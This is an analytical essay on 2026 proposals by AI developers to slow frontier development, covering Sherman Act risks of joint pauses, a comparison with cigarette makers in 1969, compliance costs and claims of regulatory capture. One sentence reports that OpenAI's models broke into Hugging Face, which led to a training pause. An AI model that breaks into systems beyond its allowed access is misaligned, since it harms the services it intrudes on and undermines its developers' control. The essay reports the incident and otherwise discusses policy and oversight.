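Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development. Their governments would seek whatever verifiable agreement they could reach with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

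Agreeing on a speed was harder because some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

He also put an upper limit on the delay. If American companies slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese would overtake them. A six-month lead, for example, would allow six months of delay in total, not six months every year.

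Three rivals answered the same day, as Berkowitz recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, whose AI company was now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve. In the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work, and the four had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

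Altman said that OpenAI would welcome a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements". That could mean an outside enforcer or just a single national standard, so the request was vaguer than his 2023 proposal for a licensing agency. He also disagreed with Amodei about what the companies needed from the government. He thought they could begin without an antitrust exemption or a new law and needed the government's help mainly with other countries.

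### A refusal and a voluntary accord

President Trump rejected the idea two days later. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that efforts to limit the technology pleased only China, according to Boak's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Vice President JD Vance found it odd that so many AI companies were begging for regulation and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

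Huamani reports that Trump also asked why companies would want rules that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". One possible answer is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a limit that would ruin a company if it alone had to obey may do it little harm if all its rivals obey too.

In Congress, by contrast, some members were urging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, with midterm elections less than two months away. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

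On 29 September the developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to "self-police", according to VandeHei and Allen's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump had dismissed guardrails about two weeks before he hosted the ceremony for these unenforceable ones. In September his administration also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

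### A speed limit and a ceiling

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked for a law, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He proposed five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier of AI. The law would let the government block the training or release of a model.

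The speed limit was the most specific proposal any of the developers had made. It would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. A developer that needs four months to build each model with the help of the last could produce three generations a year without the rule and about two with it. If AI cut that time to one month, the rule would reduce the number from twelve generations a year to three or four. The limit would therefore affect a slow developer much less than one in the runaway case that worried Amodei.

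Anthropic had already pushed back its release schedule and put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. This delay was shorter than the one Amodei wanted Congress to impose, but the company accepted it without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. He still called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo on the same day. They wanted shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and wanted each developer to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. They warned that something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if its makers had given it the right aims. Brockman had earlier helped fund the campaign against the sponsor of New York's disclosure law, so signing the memo was a considerable change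 for him.

The two plans would need different kinds of enforcement. An inspector could check Amodei's waiting period against dated records of which models the company had used. A ceiling on intelligence would require an agreed way to measure intelligence, and developers would have strong reason to dispute the results.

Other developers were less specific. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, arguing that large companies can absorb fixed costs more easily than small ones.

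Some of the pressure came from the companies' own staff. VandeHei and Allen cite a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

### How a court might judge a pause

The companies could not simply write the limits into a contract with one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade, applies when competitors agree to slow down together, though not when a developer decides to slow down on its own.

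Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Courts apply the per se rule to a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, and condemn them without asking why the companies made them.

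An agreement to limit output is a standard example of a per se antitrust violation, as Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). A joint pause looks like such an agreement because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that courts ordinarily condemn output limits as per se violations.

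The Court nevertheless judged that case, which concerned limits on televised college football, under the rule of reason, reasoning that a sports league cannot exist without some agreements between its teams. AI developers already sell their models without such agreements, so they would find it hard to claim the same treatment.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that low bids would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Defendants have to show that their agreement benefits competition, not just that it prevents a disaster.

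This makes a shared safety test easier to defend than a shared delay, which mostly makes customers wait longer. A shared test can help customers compare models and give them more confidence to buy, and a court can recognise those effects as good for competition.

The US government has treated a joint slowdown in research as an antitrust offence before. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the large carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. A judge might be more lenient with AI developers, because they would be holding back something they consider dangerous, whereas the carmakers had allegedly held back equipment that would protect the public.

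Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. But a company's lawyers have to think about years of litigation as well as the likely verdict. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

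Much depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger. The table sets out Felstead's view of several versions and of a pause required by statute.

| Who makes a developer stop | Antitrust risk |
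|---|---|
| The developer itself, under public pressure | Low, because it has agreed to nothing |
| An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test still stops the others' work |
| The developers, by a formal agreement with each other | High, with a danger of per se treatment |
| The government, by a statute binding each developer | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

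Felstead points out that a private pause works best if the companies make firm commitments, notify each other, allow verification and punish anyone who cheats, but that each of those features also helps a plaintiff prove that they had an agreement.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies agreed, largely in public on 12 September, to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result.

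A claim of this kind can become expensive even if each customer has lost little. If 20 million subscribers each received a service worth $1 a month less than it would otherwise have been, they would lose $240 million over a year, and triple damages would be $720 million.

The case looks weak on the public record. Four executives endorsed the same direction on the same day, but a plaintiff has to point to facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar public statements may not be enough. The law also allows the companies to lobby together. In 1961 the Supreme Court rejected a suit by truckers against railroads that had campaigned jointly for laws to restrict trucking, and held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors to seek a law that would limit competition. The subscribers say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption.

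### What the companies can tell each other

Competitors may exchange some information without agreeing to limit anything, and courts usually judge such exchanges under the rule of reason. Because an exchange could help competitors coordinate prices or output, it is safer to share old, aggregated or public information than one company's current plans. It is also safer to share information through an independent body than in a private call between executives.

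It would be safer for AI developers to share testing methods, security flaws and accounts of accidents. Computer security provides a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a year later Congress passed a specific exemption for it. Sharing release dates, prices, or the size and timing of planned training runs would be much riskier.

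A company would need the riskiest information to be sure that its rivals had slowed down. Embedded evaluators could partly solve this problem. An evaluator inside OpenAI could see the company's training plans and tell the public whether it had kept its promises, without giving the plans to Anthropic. But if the evaluators' reports triggered a pause at other companies, the arrangement would again resemble Felstead's version with a common auditor.

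### Ways to make a joint slowdown lawful

The least ambitious remedy is guidance from the antitrust agencies on which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept. By June 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines for collaboration between competitors, and several commenters had asked them to protect safety work. Felstead wants the guidelines to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. Guidance would reassure companies about the agencies' intentions, but it wouldn't bind courts or private plaintiffs.

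A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. These suit a detailed proposal better than general guidance does, but private parties can still sue the companies. Cullman raised the same objection in 1969, when he told senators that a government promise not to prosecute would not be enough.

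The Defense Production Act already offers stronger protection, if the president is willing to use it. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues more generally that AI companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests.

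Congress could instead pass an antitrust exemption. Senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, well before Amodei's essay drew attention to the subject, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). An exemption can stop private suits as well as federal ones, but it would not make anyone keep the agreement.

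A statute that separately limits each developer deals with both difficulties, as the broadcast ban did for the cigarette makers. Felstead calls such a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term, and Amodei asked for one in November.

### The dispute over an exemption

The case for an exemption depends on what the companies want to do. If they want to compare tests or warn each other about dangerous behaviour, the law probably already allows it, and a letter from the Justice Department could remove much of the doubt. They face a real risk of losing in court if they set a common speed for AI development. Amodei's request for a waiver covering "conversations" lies between the two, because a conversation about how fast to train models could become evidence of an agreement to slow down.

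Sacks rejected the request on the night Amodei's essay came out. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he advised the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, which he thought already gave companies a reason to be careful. If they didn't slow down without the government, he wrote, people would know that the request was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

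Sacks was right that each company could legally slow down by itself, but that would not end the race. If Anthropic and OpenAI did "agree not to build" superintelligence, their agreement would be the kind that section 1 covers. A post by a presidential adviser would not protect them from a private suit, and subscribers brought one six days later. His suspicion about the election also looks less plausible now, since Amodei and Altman asked again almost four weeks after Americans had voted.

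Product liability works better for some dangers than for others. A company that expects to pay for damage its model causes has a reason to test the model, and from 9 December 2026 European law treats standalone software as a product subject to strict liability. But no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Amodei describes, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a developer that thinks a rival will cause the same harm first.

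Other officials were just as hostile. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His agency had raised a related objection to the tobacco settlement in 1997, pointing out that companies obeying a statute need no immunity. But a company may reasonably ask for both if it expects the statute to take years.

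Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Altman's statement that OpenAI could begin without an exemption gives this charge some support, as does the reported breadth of the request. Amodei had written of a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

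Still, calling the request a "ruse" is too strong. A joint limit on speed does carry legal risk, which Felstead had set out in June, before the companies made their request. A developer that only wanted cover for collusion would have little reason to ask for a law that would bring in outside inspectors and let the government block its models. The suspicion would be fairer if the companies stopped asking for the law but kept asking for the exemption.

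For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust specialists on whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance, review letters or advisory opinions. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that, after the engineers' case, a court could not weigh safety against lost competition, and wanted the agencies to issue guidance because they could easily change it as the technology developed. A third preferred direct regulation of AI to any agreement among the companies. The Chamber did not name the contributors or count their votes, so the paper is a better guide to the range of expert opinion than to how common each view is.

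### The cigarette makers' offer and the AI developers' request

The events of autumn 2026 followed those of 1969 quite closely until the government replied.

| | Cigarette makers, 1969 | AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | FCC proposal to ban commercials, and FTC plan for warnings in all advertisements | Calls in Congress for action, including a forced pause |
| Offer | To leave television and radio by September 1970 | To slow the growth of AI capabilities, with no agreed speed or date |
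| Antitrust request | A statutory exemption, as the condition of the offer | A narrow waiver for some safety talks, which OpenAI did not think it had to wait for |
| Reply | The leading senator found the request reasonable | The president rejected regulation, and Hawley ruled out an exemption |
| Result | A ban binding every maker, signed after eight months | A voluntary accord after 17 days, and no statute by early December |

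Eleven weeks after the cigarette makers' offer, Congress had not passed their law either, so the lack of an AI statute does not yet distinguish the two cases. But by then senators with power over the cigarette bill wanted a stricter one, and the president eventually signed the legislation. The AI developers had to persuade a president who had publicly called the danger a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

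The voluntary accord more closely resembles the cigarette makers' advertising code of 1964. Lorillard and American Tobacco left that code once they expected to gain from making the claims about tar that it prohibited. An AI developer with a much better model than its rivals would be similarly tempted to leave the accord.

The threat of regulation explains less of the firms' behavior in 2026 than it did in 1969. The cigarette makers faced two agencies with definite proposals and the legal power to act from 1 July. The AI developers faced angry legislators but a friendly president, and they could have dropped the subject after Trump refused. Instead, Amodei then proposed a stricter and more detailed plan. He may have expected a future government to be harsher, but he was less clearly bargaining over a rule already on its way than Cullman was.

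Cullman maintained that nobody had proved that smoking caused disease, whereas Amodei and Altman asked for limits because they thought their own products might become uncontrollable. Plaintiffs and regulators could later use that admission against them.

The AI developers' request is also harder to grant because of what they offered to give up. Cigarette makers could sell as many cigarettes as before without television advertising, and customers lost only the commercials. AI developers compete by improving the product itself, so a slowdown deprives customers of better models. A court might therefore treat their pact as a limit on output, which would put it at greater legal risk than a pact about advertising.

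The suppliers who stood to lose were broadcasters in 1969 and makers of advanced chips and data-centre construction materials in 2026. Stocks slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's essay because slower development could reduce demand for those products. Customers sued the AI developers, whereas the cigarette makers had feared a suit from the broadcasters.

Anyone with a television could have caught a cigarette maker breaking its promise, but AI companies cannot see the training runs in data centres their rivals own or rent. That is why Amodei put evaluators at the start of his plan.

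An act of Congress could bind every major cigarette maker, but it cannot set the pace of AI development in China. Even if Amodei got everything he asked for in Washington, he would gain only as much time as the American lead over China allowed.

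## Whether AI rules would relieve the race or protect the leaders

If AI developers want a slowdown for the reason that best explains the cigarette makers' offer, a slowdown should save them money. They have a lot of spending to cut. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported from audited accounts that OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, almost one and a half times its revenue. Critics suspect that developers really want rules that smaller companies can't afford. It is also possible that the developers mean what they say about the danger.

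### What a slowdown would save

The table gives recent figures for the two developers that made the most specific proposals. Anthropic's figures come from papers it filed before going public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaked accounts and press reports.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
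| Research | $19.2 billion in 2025 | $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, for computing alone |
| Future commitments, mostly for computing | $750 billion by 2030 | $901 billion by 2045 |

OpenAI lost more from its operations in that quarter than Anthropic has in its whole existence, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The figure for OpenAI's commitments comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of its $900.9 billion in compute commitments within 12 months of 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in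 a year at its third-quarter pace.

Some of this spending resembles cigarette advertising. In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic has to order computing power years before it knows how much it will sell, and that ordering too little could send customers to competitors. If every developer orders extra for that reason, some of the capacity may sit idle. A cap on everyone's orders could then save them all money, but neither Amodei nor Altman proposed one in 2026.

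AI research differs from cigarette advertising because it improves the product. When GPT-6.2 disappointed customers, OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion for two months, a fifth below its target (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Cigarette advertising mostly moved smokers between brands, but better models also seem to bring in new spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twice what OpenAI earned in all of 2025.

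A limit on research therefore helps the developers only if it saves them more than they lose from lower sales. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. Suppose a slowdown held 2027 revenue to $70 billion. In 2025 the company spent 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. Before any savings on research, it would be about $15 billion worse off if it could avoid all of that cost on the lost sales, and $35 billion worse off if it had to pay for the computers anyway. Its entire research bill in 2025 fell between those two figures, though the 2027 bill will presumably be larger.

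The possible savings also vary a great deal from one cost to another.

| Cost | Effect of slower model development |
|---|---|
| Computing already ordered | Little saving, because developers owe much of the money whether or not they use the machines |
| Extra computing bought at short notice | A saving, if machines used for research can serve customers instead |
| Training future models | Mostly a delay in spending |
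| Serving customers | No direct saving |
| Sales and marketing | No saving, and possibly an increase |
| Price cuts | Uncertain |

The saving on short-term computing contracts could be substantial. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on these contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Moving a quarter of the research budget to customers would have doubled the amount spent on serving them.

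Sales and marketing is the closest equivalent of cigarette advertising. OpenAI spent $5.7 billion on it in 2025, five times as much as the year before. None of the developers' proposals would limit this spending, and it might grow if companies could no longer win customers with better models, much as cigarette makers moved their advertising from television into print.

AI companies might also compete harder on price. Price cuts that came with new models, together with contractual discounts, cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Fewer new models could mean fewer such cuts, or could leave companies with similar models competing only on price.

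Amodei's waiting period would save developers less money than a general slowdown, because they could keep spending on research with their older models while they waited.

Competitors not bound by a rule could take away part of what it saves the leading developers. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib point out that developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, regularly match the best models about six months later, spend a fraction as much on training, and give many of their models away. A leading developer therefore has about six months to charge a high price before customers can get a comparable model free. A rule that delayed the leader's releases by two months without slowing the followers would shorten that period to about four months. The loss might be smaller, because followers that depend on copying the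 leaders would slow down too.

Anthropic started the campaign for a slowdown in autumn 2026 and made the most detailed proposals, although it was close to breaking even and had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If saving money were the main motive, OpenAI should have pressed hardest. But OpenAI has reason to be cautious about a slowdown, since it is still trying to raise $20 billion from investors who are paying for growth.

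The evidence that AI rules would relieve developers of risk is stronger than the evidence that they would reduce spending. In his September essay, Amodei warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI development, and that it will not pace development alone. On that reading, each developer takes a risk it would rather avoid, because it expects the others to take it. A binding rule could remove that pressure even if it saved no money.

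### What compliance would cost

Sacks argues that big labs want regulation to exclude competitors, because risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", as VandeHei and Allen quote him. He thinks a company can absorb them especially easily if it sells a single family of models, and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building. If each review cost $1 million, for example, a company that had built 50 custom models would pay $50 million, compared with $1 million for a developer with one model.

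The regulatory adviser Eric Miller makes a similar charge in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He compares Amodei's plan to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market. He argues that a ten-person start-up could not comply with rules written for a company of Anthropic's size. If the rules also drove out open models, the businesses that use those models would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic.

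Amodei told such critics in August 2026 that Anthropic tried to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors", according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). He added that many of the rules Anthropic had favoured exempted companies with little revenue or low training costs, or applied only to the most capable models.

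The state laws mostly support him. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315 also targets large frontier developers and will require them to have annual independent audits from 2028. These laws place little burden on a start-up that adapts someone else's model for a hospital or law firm.

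An example shows how much the thresholds matter. Suppose a law requires a developer to pay for 25 outside evaluators at $400,000 each, a total of $10 million a year. That is roughly what Anthropic offers its entry-level staff, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its third-quarter pace | $68 billion | 0.015 percent |
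| Firm just above the threshold | $500 million | 2 percent |
| Firm just below the threshold | $499 million | None |
| Start-up, if the law had no threshold | $5 million | 200 percent |

The burden on the firm just above the threshold is more than 130 times as heavy as Anthropic's, so Sacks is right that a fixed cost favours the largest companies. But the state laws spare start-ups, the companies he and Miller worry about most. The threshold could also lead a firm with $499 million in revenue to put off growing or sell itself to a larger company, because earning another $1 million would cost it $10 million.

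A $10 million audit would be a minor expense for a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Anthropic spent nearly a thousand times as much on research computing in six months. The cost of training keeps far more companies away from the frontier than an audit would.

The audit matters much more to companies that spend little to catch up with the leaders. DeepSeek put the cost of training one of its models at $294,000, not counting the earlier model it was built on. A $10 million audit would cost 34 times as much. A threshold based on computing power would probably exempt such a model today, but computing gets cheaper every year. If legislators never raise the threshold, a rule written for a few very large companies will eventually apply to ordinary ones. Amodei's June plan for testing used a computing threshold, so it could have this effect even if nobody intended it.

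### Whether a slowdown would freeze the leaders' advantage

Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have also argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). The effect would depend on the kind of limit.

If one developer is six months ahead of another, a waiting period that adds two months to each new generation for both keeps the follower behind. If the rule applies only to the developer in front, the follower can use those months to catch up. A ceiling on capability, which Altman and Brockman proposed, helps followers most, because the leader has to stop when it reaches the ceiling and six months later the follower is selling an equally capable model. So the objection has some force against a waiting period that binds everyone, but much less against OpenAI's plan.

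An AI developer's request that rules cover open-weight or Chinese models is, by itself, weak evidence of its motive. A developer seeking relief from the race would want the rules to cover strong competitors behind it, and so would a developer trying to exclude rivals.

Amodei's support for limits on exporting advanced chips to China is better evidence of exclusion, since those limits hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals without restricting Anthropic. But he also supports them on national security grounds, as do people with no stake in Anthropic. Miller thinks the limits have backfired, because China responded by spending billions of dollars on its own chip industry.

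### Whether the developers believe their warnings

Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning is weak evidence of sincere fear, because companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

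Some of Amodei's critics accept that he is sincere. The investor Gavin Baker, who attacked Amodei's warnings in August, said in September that he surely meant his new proposals, but that they "would be good for his business over the long-term". Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, also thinks Amodei believes what he writes, though he does not say the same of Altman or Musk.

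Karpf replies that sincerity doesn't make Anthropic's interests the same as the public's. In his view, each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and Amodei can revise them whenever they hinder the company. Karpf writes that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

The general point is sound. In Yandle's story the Baptist and the bootlegger are different people, but a chief executive can be both, and may not be able to tell which motive is stronger. But Karpf goes too far in claiming that every proposal helps Anthropic. A government that can block releases could block Anthropic's best model, and the company would then lose sales to a rival with a slightly weaker one.

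The developers' voluntary actions are better evidence than their statements, especially where they gave something up. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the delay was substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

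A rough estimate suggests he is right. Anthropic earns about $7.8 billion in six weeks at its third-quarter pace. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, releasing it six weeks late would cost almost $800 million. However, the company used the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights harder to steal. A company that cared only about profit would also want to protect such a valuable asset.

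OpenAI's record is more mixed. It paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and in August it was still holding back some of its largest training runs while it added safety controls. The pause followed a public accident, so it shows less about OpenAI's motives than a voluntary delay would. OpenAI also said in August that its unreleased model Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety rules. By late October customers were using Astra, and Mowshowitz listed its quality as one of Anthropic's problems. OpenAI may have made the model safer before releasing it, but the warning did not delay the release for long.

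Letting evaluators work inside the company costs Anthropic little money, but it could be a real sacrifice if they were free to publish damaging findings. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to, and that evaluators who depend on Anthropic for access would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron. Amodei suggested METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, as the evaluator. According to Olson, sceptics in the industry say that METR has too many financial and personal ties to Anthropic for rival AI companies to accept it.

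The developers have also acted in ways that are hard to reconcile with a wish to slow down. They kept releasing models, and Anthropic's reported commitments rose by $5.5 billion between two versions of its prospectus published eight days apart. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for these commitments. Each new one makes a slowdown riskier for Anthropic, because it will owe much of the money even if its sales stop growing.

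An AI developer can sincerely ask for a rule while it continues to release models. A company that wants its rivals to stop but expects them to continue will continue too, as Philip Morris did when it advertised on television until the last legal day. The computing contracts are stronger evidence against the developers' sincerity, since some run until 2045 and will make restraint more expensive long after the present race. But a sincere company would also sign them if it thought it had to stay near the frontier to have any influence.

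The share sale gave Amodei less of an excuse to put growth first than one might expect. Anthropic's founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is also legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Outside shareholders would find it hard to make Amodei speed up, though the company's debts to its suppliers might force him to.

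Some people who share Amodei's fears think he has asked for too little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian governments to build advanced AI first. That is a serious reason, but avoiding a pause also lets Anthropic remain a leader, so his position is no evidence that he would put safety first if that meant losing the company's lead. The delayed training suggests that he would give up at least some profit for safety.

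### What would show regulatory capture

Sacks and Miller both accuse Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the economic historian David Moss set a demanding standard for that charge in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser must first say what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could disprove. The accuser must then show that a rule or its enforcement shifted from that interest towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. Showing that a company supported a rule or made money from it isn't enough.

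By this standard, nobody can yet show that Anthropic has captured federal AI regulation, because Congress has not passed the rule. To support his prediction that it will, Sacks would need to explain which safeguards the public needs and which parts of Amodei's plan go beyond them in ways that favour Anthropic. The high thresholds in the state laws weaken the prediction, but Amodei's influence over the wording of a future federal law could support it.

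Carpenter and Moss also describe corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that apply to it. The lobbying over California's SB 1047, including Anthropic's successful request to soften the bill, is a better candidate for corrosive capture than for the kind Sacks describes. Anyone making that case would still have to show that the stronger bill would have served the public better, and supporters and opponents never agreed about that.

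Capture can be a matter of degree. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no rule at all, and weak when special interests make a rule less useful but it still does more good than harm. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite extensive food safety rules. Large chains probably comply more easily than small owners, but the public still benefits from safe food. An AI law could likewise give Anthropic some advantage and still be worth having. The comparison is less reassuring about competition, because thousands of people can afford to open a restaurant but only a few companies can train a frontier model.

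### Rules that would relieve without excluding

The details of a rule can make it more useful for ending a race or for protecting the companies that are winning it.

| Choice | Better for relief | Better for protecting the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Covers every developer near the frontier | Covers small firms far behind it |
| Standards | The government sets them | The leading developers set them |
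| Cost of audits | Rises with a developer's revenue | The same for every developer |
| State laws | Stricter ones remain in force | A weak federal law replaces them |
| Open models | Same tests for equally dangerous models | A general ban on releasing weights |
| Duration | Ends unless Congress renews it | Permanent |

A threshold based on how close a model is to the frontier would avoid some of the problems with one based on a fixed amount of computing. Congress could, for example, exempt any model no more capable than those that had been freely downloadable for a year. This would exempt low-cost followers but still cover a small company that suddenly overtook the leaders. Regulators would need a trustworthy way to compare models' capabilities, which would be harder than checking a company's accounts.

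Whoever pays the auditors has some influence over them. Karpf sees two bad outcomes if evaluators work inside Anthropic. People who have invested heavily in the company might pay them salaries like those of its staff, or the evaluators might earn much less and hope for a job there.

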